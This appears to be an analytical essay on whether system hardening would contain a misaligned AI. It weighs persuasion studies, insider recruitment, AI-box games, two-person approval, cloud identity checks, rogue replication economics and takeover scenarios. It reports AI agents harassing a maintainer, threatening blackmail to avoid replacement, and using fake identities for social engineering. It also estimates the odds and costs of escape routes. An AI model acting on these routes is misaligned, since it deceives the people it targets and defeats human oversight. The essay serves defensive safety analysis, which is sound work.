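Installing a stranger's app is much closer to a security breach than clicking a link. But the sample was tiny, and the two partners recommended different apps, so some volunteers may have preferred one app to the other. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not practised fraudsters. The volunteers also knew they were in a study, which probably made the request seem safer.

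The evidence on opinions is much stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who had strong incentives to persuade, including world champion debaters competing for £1,000 prizes. After a conversation of about 14 minutes, the debaters had moved opinions on British policy by 8.3 points out of 100, and AI had moved them by 4.6 points more. Coaching against the AI narrowed the gap but did not close it.

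AI's persuasive advantage seems to come mostly from how much it writes. It replied almost instantly with about 300 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

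Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36% to 42% of the change remained after one month. This fading wouldn't matter to an AI that needs one approval this afternoon, but one that needs a loyal helper for a year would have to keep talking to the person, which takes it very little effort.

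Changing people's opinions is also different from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which a short conversation with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had disagreed, while signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause.

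If the same is true inside companies, an AI would more easily get a sympathetic employee to act than convert a loyal one. This is a large extrapolation, though, because signing a petition is legal and takes a minute, while an administrator who hands over control of a system breaks a rule and risks their career and perhaps prison. The administrator can also usually ask a colleague first. None of these experiments asked trained staff to do anything like that, so they can't show how often an AI would succeed.

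### Helpers who know what they are doing

North Korea has placed workers inside foreign companies by having them apply for remote jobs under false names. The companies that hire them give them logins, so they don't need to break in. In one scheme, North Koreans used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to get work at more than 100 US companies, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*.

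The schemes depended on people in the United States who knowingly helped deceive employers. Fortune (2025) describes how Christina Chapman charged $176,850 to keep workers' laptops at her home, install software that let them log in from abroad, and fill in identity forms. CyberScoop's *American duo sentenced for hosting laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* reports that two men hosted laptops in separate schemes that affected almost 70 companies. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, sold stolen identities that North Koreans used to get hired at 40 companies (Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*).

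An AI could use the same method. It could do the remote work itself, perhaps for many employers at once, and fake a face for video interviews. It would still need someone to receive the laptops, but it wouldn't have to tell that person it was an AI. Such schemes can fail because each laptop host is a witness who can lead investigators to the rest of the scheme. By May 2026, American courts had sentenced eight hosts in the North Korean cases in five months, according to the Justice Department.

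Some insiders act out of conviction rather than for money. During the Second World War, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union details of the atomic bomb because he believed in communism. Some people might likewise help an AI because they thought it deserved freedom or would govern better than humans. The petition experiments suggest that such people would be the easiest to persuade.

An AI could also intimidate people. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting library Matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent. The agent looked into his background and published an article attacking his character (The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*). Willison (2026), a software developer, thought the agent could have done this on its own, though outsiders can't easily tell how much its owner told it to do. In simulations that Anthropic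 published in 2025, models from several developers threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair if he replaced them.

Approaching people is risky, however, because anyone who refuses may report the attempt. Suppose 5% of employees would accept a bribe, and half of those who refuse would tell the company. An AI that approached people at random would have about a 10% chance of finding a helper before someone reported it. If it could identify people who were 50% likely to accept, its chance would rise to 67%. An AI's main advantage in recruiting insiders may therefore be its ability to identify people who are likely to accept.

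### What an AI could do that a fraudster can't

Giving each target personal attention used to take a lot of human work. In Czybik and colleagues' study, a researcher needed almost 12 hours to write 100 emails, or about seven minutes each, while the AI models produced one every 45 seconds on a single machine. A fraud gang has to house and supervise the people who write to its victims. An AI could hold thousands of conversations at once, in any common language, and remember what each person had told it.

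An AI can also invent people to support its request. In AISI's July incident, the Mythos 5 agent researched the maintainers of the open-source project it was targeting, then created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve its code. The agent also sent files and messages meant to get people, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. AISI had never seen a model target real people with social engineering.

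AISI noticed the agent because its traffic passed through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The maintainer's refusal didn't alert AISI. A person who turns down a strange request may not know whom to tell, or may think it isn't worth reporting.

A misaligned AI would have a further advantage at its own developer, where staff already work with it. The persuasion trials all involved strangers, but Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective. An engineer who has accepted a thousand useful changes from an AI may barely read the next one. If the AI also helps with email, it could learn who is in a hurry, who resents management and how each person writes. We can learn very little about this situation from the phishing trials.

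### The AI-box games

People debated whether an AI could talk its way out of confinement long before any AI could hold a good conversation. Some told Yudkowsky that they could just keep saying no. He offered to test this in a role-play, with himself as the AI and the other person as the gatekeeper who decides whether to release it. They would talk for at least two hours in a private chat, and he would pay the gatekeeper $10 if he failed to win release. Yudkowsky describes two games in 2002, against Nathan Russell and David McFadzean, and both released him.

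According to *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, the rules forbid the AI player from offering real bribes or making real threats, and a release doesn't count if the gatekeeper was tricked into it. Yudkowsky later played three more games, after people offered him thousands of dollars. He won one and lost two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose (*AI-box experiment*).

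Three wins in five games would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, another player, called Tuxedage, reports more wins and proposes changes to rules they found lacking. Others have played the AI and lost, sometimes to gatekeepers who were just bored. Nobody has a full count, and wins probably get more attention than losses because they are more surprising.

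The greater difficulty is that Yudkowsky and his gatekeepers kept their conversations secret, so nobody else can tell whether his arguments would also have worked for a real AI. One commenter, in *Here's my theory on this particular AI-Box experiment*, suspects that Yudkowsky asked gatekeepers to consider how the public would react to the result. If news of a gatekeeper's defeat would make people take AI risk more seriously, that would be a good reason to release a pretend AI but not a real one.

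The games show that someone determined to refuse can still give in, but they provide little evidence about how often a real gatekeeper would. A real gatekeeper would have far more to lose, which should make refusal easier, but a real AI might be much more persuasive than Yudkowsky and have months instead of hours. A gatekeeper at work could also wait overnight before deciding and ask other people, which the game does not allow.

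Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could do far more than persuade people. If one wrote explanations of a design for molecular machines, he would expect it to be able to take control of its readers in ways he would not understand even after someone told him what happened. People would therefore need good reasons to trust such an AI before reading its arguments.

Nobody can test this claim directly without such an AI. In the persuasion trials, AI won by making more factual claims than a person can, which is a familiar method. The trials showed no sign of a hidden way to control people, but they are weak evidence about a far more capable system. The claim also requires that some text can reliably make a particular person do a particular thing. Cults and confidence tricks can lead people to act against their own interests, but they usually need time and fail with most people. Outsiders can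 also often explain afterwards how they worked.

A defence against such an AI can't depend on the judgment of the people who read its messages. A developer could deny those people the power to release it, but one of them, under its influence, might persuade a colleague who has that power. The multiple-choice restriction that Babcock and colleagues discuss would help more, because readers would never see text the AI had written.

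### Limiting what one person can give away

The usual reply is that hardening covers people as well as software. A company can't stop all its employees from being deceived, but it can ensure that an attacker gains little by deceiving one of them. Czybik and colleagues recommend least privilege, separate networks and a second login factor because they expect some recipients of phishing emails to click despite training. BIFOLD, the research institute where two of them work, advises organisations to assume that phishing will eventually compromise some accounts.

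At the freight company, login keys that can't be phished would have protected the payroll clerk who typed a password into a fake page. A list of approved programs would have stopped the dispatcher from installing the supplier's software. Neither would stop the administrator, who has a valid key and can change the list.

KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, tested this kind of defence by accident. In July 2024 it reported that it had hired a North Korean worker whom four video interviews and a background check had failed to expose. When the new employee's laptop began to load malware, security software raised an alert, and staff isolated the machine within about half an hour. The intruder reached no customer data because new employees had very little access.

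Organisations can require two people to approve the most dangerous actions. The earlier formula for repeated attempts shows how much this helps. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI asks staff to approve a harmful request and can deceive any one person 10% of the time. After each failed attempt, there is some chance that somebody reports it and the organisation stops the AI.

| Who has to approve | One request succeeds | Success before a report, if staff report 20% of failures | Success before a report, if staff report 1% |
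|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 10% | 36% | 92% |
| Two people who judge separately | 1% | 5% | 50% |
| Two people, where the second follows the first half the time | 5% | 21% | 84% |

A second approver helps a lot, but only if that person checks the request and staff report the ones they refuse. If almost no one reports refused requests, the AI can keep asking until it finds two careless people. Companies can improve reporting cheaply, for example by giving staff one obvious place to send strange requests and never punishing false alarms.

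Two-person approval also helps against bribery. In the earlier example, an AI that approached employees at random had about a 10% chance of finding one helper before anyone reported it. Its chance of finding two would be about 1%. Even if it could pick out people who were 50% likely to accept, its chance would fall from 67% for one helper to 44% for two.

Guarded military sites have used such limits for decades. The United States does not let anyone be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each of the two people present must be able to tell if the other does something wrong. The LessWrong respondent who favoured work on confined settings mentioned military research sites with isolated networks, where guards search people for USB sticks on the way out. The respondent thought AI developers could get much of the same protection with less intrusive measures.

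These sites have had serious failures. Fuchs worked at Los Alamos, behind fences and under mail censorship. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, had insisted that the scientists there talk freely with one another about their research, because the work would otherwise go too slowly. Edward Snowden could copy a huge number of secret files in 2013 partly because he was a system administrator. The NSA announced a two-person rule for administrators only afterwards.

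Model weights are easier to guard than the secrets Fuchs took, because he could memorise a bomb design but nobody can memorise a terabyte of numbers. Searches and limits on copying can therefore protect weights even from an insider who knows the system well. They do much less to protect a password or to stop an insider from giving the AI more access on the developer's own servers.

### When everyone with a say is deceived

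A second approver adds much less protection if both approvers rely on the same false evidence. Two Arup employees on the same fake call might both have approved the transfers. At an AI developer, the AI may write the code, test it and summarise the results for every approver. If the summary is dishonest, adding approvers who rely on it helps very little. At least one approver needs information that the AI has not produced or altered, such as a test on a separate system or a phone call to someone they know.

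Such checks also become less effective with repetition, because an approver who sees 200 harmless requests a day will start to approve them without reading them. AI screening like that Shlegeris proposes for staff commands could reduce the approver's workload, if developers can trust the screening AI.

Most organisations won't do any of this thoroughly. The freight company may have a single administrator, and hiring another just to approve requests would be expensive. Limits on what each person can do therefore have the same weakness as patches, because an AI looking for any company it can use would find plenty where one deceived or corrupt person can give away nearly everything.

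Senior people are a harder problem, because they can change the rules. The two-person rule for American nuclear weapons applies to the crews who handle and launch them, but the president can order a launch without anyone else's consent. Similarly, the head of an AI company could decide to give a model more access, or to drop an approval step that slows research down. Staff would then follow procedure in making the change, so it would not set off any alarms.

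An AI could encourage a developer to loosen its controls without lying. It might produce excellent work for a year and let its managers conclude that the controls were a waste of money. They would be right if the AI were trustworthy, which makes the mistake hard to recognise. A government could require an outside body to agree before a developer loosens its most important controls. A misaligned AI would then have to convince people who don't depend on it for their work, and do so again whenever the body's members changed.

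## What an AI could get without breaking in

Much of what a misaligned AI might want is for sale, so it may not need a bribed administrator or a software flaw. People also pay for useful work, and they give AI systems access and authority to get things done. Premise 4 is that these routes would not make up for the loss of break-ins. How far that is true differs between compute, money, access and influence.

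### Compute for rent

Cloud providers rent chips to customers who can pay and whose identity they accept. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) considers how AI agents outside human control could pay for and obtain chips. In its scenario, the agents raise money through email fraud, posing as executives or suppliers to ask for payments. METR estimated that they could earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year by taking a modest share of this fraud. They could then get chips through shell companies or from ordinary retailers.

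METR used the equivalent of about 10,000 of Nvidia's widely used AI chip, the H100, as a threshold for a large population of rogue AI agents. The METR authors disagreed about whether agents would reach it. Agents seem able to get enough money. At a round figure of $2 an hour each, renting 10,000 H100s costs about $175 million a year. Finding suppliers who would rent out that many chips without looking closely at the customer would probably be harder.

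Ten thousand chips could run a lot of agents, though the largest AI data centres hold more than ten times as many. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so even a very large model, with 10 terabytes of weights, would fit on 16 servers of eight chips each. The AI could load 78 copies, and each copy can work on many tasks at once.

The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, published in 2025, tested the separate skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet. Its 20 kinds of task include opening a cloud account, moving money and setting up a working copy on another machine. Most outside services were simulated. The seven models tested were good at navigating cloud providers' websites, choosing machines of the right size and paying in cryptocurrency. They failed completely at know-your-customer checks, the identity checks that banks and some cloud providers make before serving a client.

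On 15 of the 20 kinds of task, the best model was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten tries. That standard is generous, since a model that succeeds in only 7% of independent tries would meet it, but an AI that can retry without penalty needs only one success. AISI expected results on the identity check to improve substantially because better image generators had come out after the test.

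Later results were better overall. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers 11 of the 20 kinds of task. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models were best at getting compute and money and worst at installing copies and keeping them running, the stage Palisade studied in 2026. The combined score doesn't show how well they did on identity checks. The institute also cautions that the tasks are simplified and that a real AI would have to complete them in sequence without anyone noticing.

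### What identity checks would catch

The United States has been slow to adopt rules on cloud customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers, but AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as not enacted (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*). The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the act would let the department's export-control bureau regulate how foreigners use American technology over the internet. A bill introduced in June would let providers report suspected misuse but not require them to (*US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act*, 2026).

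Haslam (2026) reports in *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* that the bureau issued an interim rule in November meant to stop customers from getting around chip export controls by renting the chips remotely. V³ Aware's *Trump administration issues end-user ID rule for overseas data centers* describes requirements for overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran and Cuba.

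These measures are mainly a response to China. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues for identity checks because Chinese organisations had used restricted chips undetected. A misaligned AI could use the stolen identities of Americans, as the North Korean schemes did. It would then appear to be a domestic customer, whom a rule about foreigners doesn't cover.

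Even a universal identity check can establish only that a real person opened the account, not who decides what the chips do. Someone might knowingly rent servers for an AI, or might do so believing that they work for an ordinary start-up. The check still helps, because the AI needs a person for each account, and that person could get nervous, tell someone or be questioned.

Providers could also look at how customers behave. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) suggests watching for unusual patterns in how software rents machines, and making fully automated customers go through extra steps. These measures don't depend on the customer's identity documents, but many legitimate companies now let AI agents rent machines for them. Suppose 10 of a provider's 100,000 automated customers are rogue AIs, and a test flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. The test would flag nine rogue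 AIs and about a thousand innocent customers. A provider could investigate a thousand accounts, but it could hardly cut them all off at once.

### Can anyone lock down legitimate compute?

AI safety researchers disagree about how well governments could keep rogue agents from buying or renting chips. The optimists concede that crime is hard to stop, but think it is much easier to stop an AI from spending the proceeds on compute. The best chips come from very few manufacturers and mostly go to large buyers. An AI also becomes easier to notice as it uses more of them.

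The pessimists reply that many chips are already spread around the world, including gaming cards that can run AI models. Some rental providers ask for almost no identification. One participant in this debate said they had just rented three eight-chip H100 servers without an identity check. Recruits and front companies could buy computing power for the AI. If some countries imposed strict controls, others might stay lax to attract business. A rogue AI population could also split into many separate groups, so that finding one would not reveal the rest.

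The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A leading pessimist claims only that rogue AIs of roughly human ability would be hard to shut down completely. He expects the world to be able to keep most of the chip supply from them, and he doesn't claim that they could get even 5% of all chips or rival a well-funded developer. The rogue AIs' position would also worsen over time, as newer, more tightly controlled chips made the untracked ones less important.

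Premise 4 depends more on how much compute rogue AIs can get than on whether they can get any. Qu and colleagues argue that central control by governments and providers would affect how common self-supporting agents are but wouldn't prevent them altogether. They present this as a reason for concern, but a large reduction would still provide most of the support the case for hardening needs, because an AI that can rent less compute loses more when it can't steal any.

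Developers with far more chips would normally soon surpass a rogue AI. If governments imposed a long pause on AI development, they would not, and the rogue AI could keep improving. Optimists answer that a world able to enforce such a pause would already be tracking chips closely. But tracking a few large data centres is easier than finding every small one, so a pause could stop developers and still leave rogue agents running.

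### Money from fraud and from work

An AI can steal money by breaking into a bank or a cryptocurrency exchange, but email fraud may need only a convincing message. People lose enough money to scams to make METR's revenue estimate plausible. By one rough estimate, 6% of people in Britain lose about $200 each to scams every year, or $800 million in total. Britain has about 2.3% of the world economy, so the worldwide figure would be around $35 billion. An AI would need half a percent of that to rent 10,000 H100s.

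Banks and intended victims are the defense against this kind of fraud. An employee can call head office before paying, and a bank can hold a large transfer for a day to give people time to check. The fraudster also needs accounts to receive the money, so the identity checks apply here too. Hardening software helps little, except by making real mailboxes harder to take over.

Legitimate work leaves no victims to complain. Qu and colleagues use the term "self-sovereign agent" for an AI system that pays its own way, can move or copy itself between providers, and keeps going without human help. To pay its own way, it needs expected revenue R to cover its costs:

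E[R] ≥ C(model) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

The last term covers work the agent has to redo after failing. They cite a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Running a cheap model can cost about a dollar an hour, or $168 a week, so this agent might have barely broken even before its other costs.

An AI that had copied its own weights out of a leading developer would have much higher costs, because no provider would offer that model at a low shared price. With 10 terabytes of weights, it would need 128 H100s, which cost $256 an hour at the earlier rate. The income from two thousand blog posts a week wouldn't come close to covering that. But the same chips could serve many tasks at once, so ten jobs paying $26 an hour each would cover the rent. An AI that could reliably do a software engineer's work would have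 little difficulty earning that much.

AI's ability to do such work has improved quickly. Qu and colleagues cite a test in which leading agents completed only 2.5% of realistic freelance projects to a professional standard. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take people about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and that autonomous replication was thought to require tasks lasting weeks. Less than a year later, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to verify. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do, all of which a rogue AI would need to run a business.

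It would also need somewhere to keep its money, such as a cryptocurrency wallet. Whoever holds a wallet's secret key controls it, so an AI can use one without proving who it is, and nobody can switch the wallet off. Qu and colleagues point out that some sellers of computing and AI services already accept cryptocurrency. They suggest that courts could freeze or seize an agent's funds, but that is difficult if only the agent has the key. A court could more easily order exchanges and cloud providers to refuse the agent's payments, which would leave it with fewer places to spend its money.

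### Staying ahead of shutdowns

A rogue AI with an income can still lose its machines. Under Qu and colleagues' criterion, a population of copies can last only if it starts new copies faster than people shut down old ones. As an invented example, suppose that, on average, each copy starts another every ten days and survives for twenty. The population then doubles about every two weeks. If investigators cut average survival to ten days, the population stops growing, and if they cut it to five, the population halves about every week.

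Chance matters a lot while the population is small. With the first set of numbers, a single copy and all its descendants have a 50% chance of dying out, because somebody may find the first copy before it has started another. Ten copies have only about a 0.1% chance of dying out if they run independently. Efforts to shut down a rogue deployment are therefore worth much more in its first days than later. But the copies may not be independent, and if they all pay from one wallet or rent from one provider, a single discovery could expose them all.

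Hardening slows the AI's spread by denying it computers it could use for free, and strict identity checks by providers make it slower to rent new ones. Neither helps shut down a copy that is already running, which takes investigators, cooperative providers and usually courts in more than one country.

### An AI that already has a login

Firewalls and login keys protect the freight company from outsiders. But if the company uses an AI agent to manage its cloud account, the agent needs a login that can start machines. A misaligned agent could then start machines on that account with a single permitted command, without the break-in imagined earlier.

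AI developers are in this position on a much larger scale. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes internal agents that work autonomously and with broad permissions on the research and infrastructure behind the next generation of models. A misaligned agent there would be close to both the weights and the chips. If a developer had 100,000 chips and its staff wouldn't notice 1% of them doing unexplained work, an agent that schedules the company's computing jobs could divert 1,000 chips, which would cost about $17.5 million a year to rent.

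In its assessment of February to March 2026, METR considered small rogue deployments plausible. It judged that the agents could not have hidden one of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. The small deployments would probably have been at the stage of the race described above where one discovery could end them. This is reassuring only if someone at the company has a reason to investigate.

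METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but none had appeared by early December. The models have changed a great deal since March, so the original conclusion may be out of date. In September, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, recommended that developers give outside evaluators employee-level access to examine how the developers monitor internal agents and what those agents may do. It also called for detailed public reports at least every three months. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive such access at Anthropic and that METR would publish its assessments.

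Most checks on an agent with legitimate access are internal: least privilege, spending limits, approval by a second person and monitoring by a trusted model. These are also part of hardening, but they have to control what an authorised user does. For example, the verified budget program described earlier would stop both a thief and the company's own agent from overspending.

Ordinary permissions can miss an agent that uses its existing access to acquire more. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) points out that a permitted request for a cloud machine may return either one that can only read a few files or one with broad powers across the company. The paper therefore treats each new account, key or machine as requiring a new decision about access. Amazon's cloud service already separates permission to start a machine from permission to give that machine a particular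 role, but such rules differ between providers.

An agent may even copy itself as part of its job. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tests agents as they manage a realistic computing service, with tasks such as spreading the workload or keeping the service available. Starting another copy can be a sensible way to do these tasks, so a ban on copying would sometimes interfere with the work. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that agents register every copy they create. An unregistered copy could not make regulated transactions, and limits on the parent's spending would also cover its copies. This would work inside a system that every important provider had joined, but it would not cover an AI that rented machines elsewhere.

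### Many workers, one aim

Influence is the resource an AI is least likely to get by breaking in. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky's essay on the blog Cold Takes, argues that AI systems could gain a great deal of influence by becoming very numerous, even if they were no cleverer than people.

The argument starts from an AI that can do anything a person working remotely can do. Training such a system takes far more computation than running it, so the chips used for training could then run many copies. For example, if training takes 10^30 operations and one copy needs 10^14 a second, or about 3.2 × 10^21 a year, the computation used for training would run about 320 million copies for a year. Karnofsky estimates several hundred million copies, or 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

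These copies could do well-paid work, such as engineering or trading, and spend their earnings on more hardware. They could also research how to run more copies on the same chips. If they had a common aim that people opposed, their main weakness would be that people could switch off the servers. Karnofsky thinks they could find human allies to rent property and computers for them. The AIs might threaten or deceive some allies, and win over others with an honest promise of good treatment once the AIs were in charge. Because the property would officially belong to people, the authorities might not realise that AIs were using it.

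The argument assumes that the AIs work together. Copies of one model might, but it is less obvious that systems from rival developers would, and some could warn people about the others. Karnofsky answers that a balance of power among AI systems doesn't help if all of them have aims that conflict with ours and are willing to coordinate. That is true, but the danger then depends on many developers building misaligned AIs that are willing to work together, or on one model being used nearly everywhere.

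An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so the 10,000 H100s in METR's threshold could run at most about 100,000 copies on the same assumptions. That is about one three-thousandth of the population in Karnofsky's example. An AI is very unlikely to reach hundreds of millions of copies through fraud and front companies, but it could if people chose to run that many because the work was profitable.

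### Authority that people give away

Karnofsky expects people to give AI systems most of this access themselves. Companies would use AI systems in senior decision-making, factories and perhaps weapons because doing so was profitable. Misaligned systems could behave well for years, since people would respond by continuing to deploy more of them and give them more responsibilities.

Suppose a freight company lets an AI plan its routes. The results are good, so the company also lets it set prices, then negotiate with suppliers, then recommend which managers to promote. A few years later, nobody on staff can plan routes, and switching the AI off would stop deliveries for weeks. No security system would have raised an alarm, because the owners approved every step.

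Hardening offers almost no protection against this, so this is the most serious objection to premise 1. The company's protection is its ability to take the authority back. To keep that ability, it could retain a few people who know the work, use a second AI from another developer, and run the business without the main AI for a day every few months. All of this costs money, and a competitor that skips it can charge less.

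Qu and colleagues expect a few developers to go further and release an AI that nobody controls, for profit or as an experiment. They mention Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social-media account and cryptocurrency wallet, as an early and only partly independent case. An AI released this way starts with money, a place to run and no owner looking for it, so it skips the stages at which a developer's security might have stopped it.

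Still, people can limit the authority they give an AI in ways they can't limit authority it steals. They can decide that no AI will run a weapons network, and a well-hardened network would prevent an AI from taking control anyway.

### How much slower, and how visible

Defenders of hardening can accept that all these routes exist but argue that they are slower and easier to notice than break-ins. If so, preventing break-ins would force an AI to use methods that give people more time to respond.

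How much slower depends on how profitable the AI's other activities are. Suppose it starts with 128 rented chips, enough to run one copy of a very large model, and spends all its profits on renting more. Or suppose it first steals $35 million, enough to rent 2,000 chips for a year. The table shows how long it would take in each case to reach METR's threshold of 10,000 chips at various invented growth rates.

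| Growth in chips per month | Starting with 128 chips | Starting with 2,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46 months | 17 months |
| 20% | 24 months | 9 months |
| 50% | 11 months | 4 months |
| 100% | 6 months | 2 months |

Preventing the theft delays the AI by more than two years if its business grows slowly, but by only about four months if the business doubles every month. Hardening is therefore most useful against an AI that is good at break-ins and mediocre at making money. It would matter less as AI systems got better at ordinary paid work, which their developers are training them to do.

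The claim about visibility is partly right. Renting, buying and hiring leave contracts, payments and witnesses, and fraud leaves victims. Present systems are also poor at hiding what they do. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, notes that models in the recent incidents left a lot of evidence. But people can see a transaction without noticing anything wrong with it. A company with few staff, a large cloud bill and customers it has never met would have looked strange ten years ago, but in late 2026 it could be an ordinary small AI business.

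Karnofsky expects some warning signs before an attempt to take power, but doubts that people would act on them in time. He compares this to a revolution, in which most of the population stays quiet until there is a real chance of winning. The comparison fits AI systems with widespread authority better than a rogue AI with a few rented servers. Police can raid a rogue AI's front company as soon as they identify it, but a government that began to suspect the AI running its ports and hospitals would have to weigh that suspicion against the harm of shutting those services down.

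If an AI is outside its developer's systems, hardening pushes it towards slower routes, where banks, cloud providers and police have some chance of noticing it. Their checks won't be much use unless they cover both domestic and automated customers. An AI still working inside those systems isn't forced onto the slower routes, because it already has chips, credentials and people who rely on it. Only limits on what it may start, spend and approve would make it look elsewhere.
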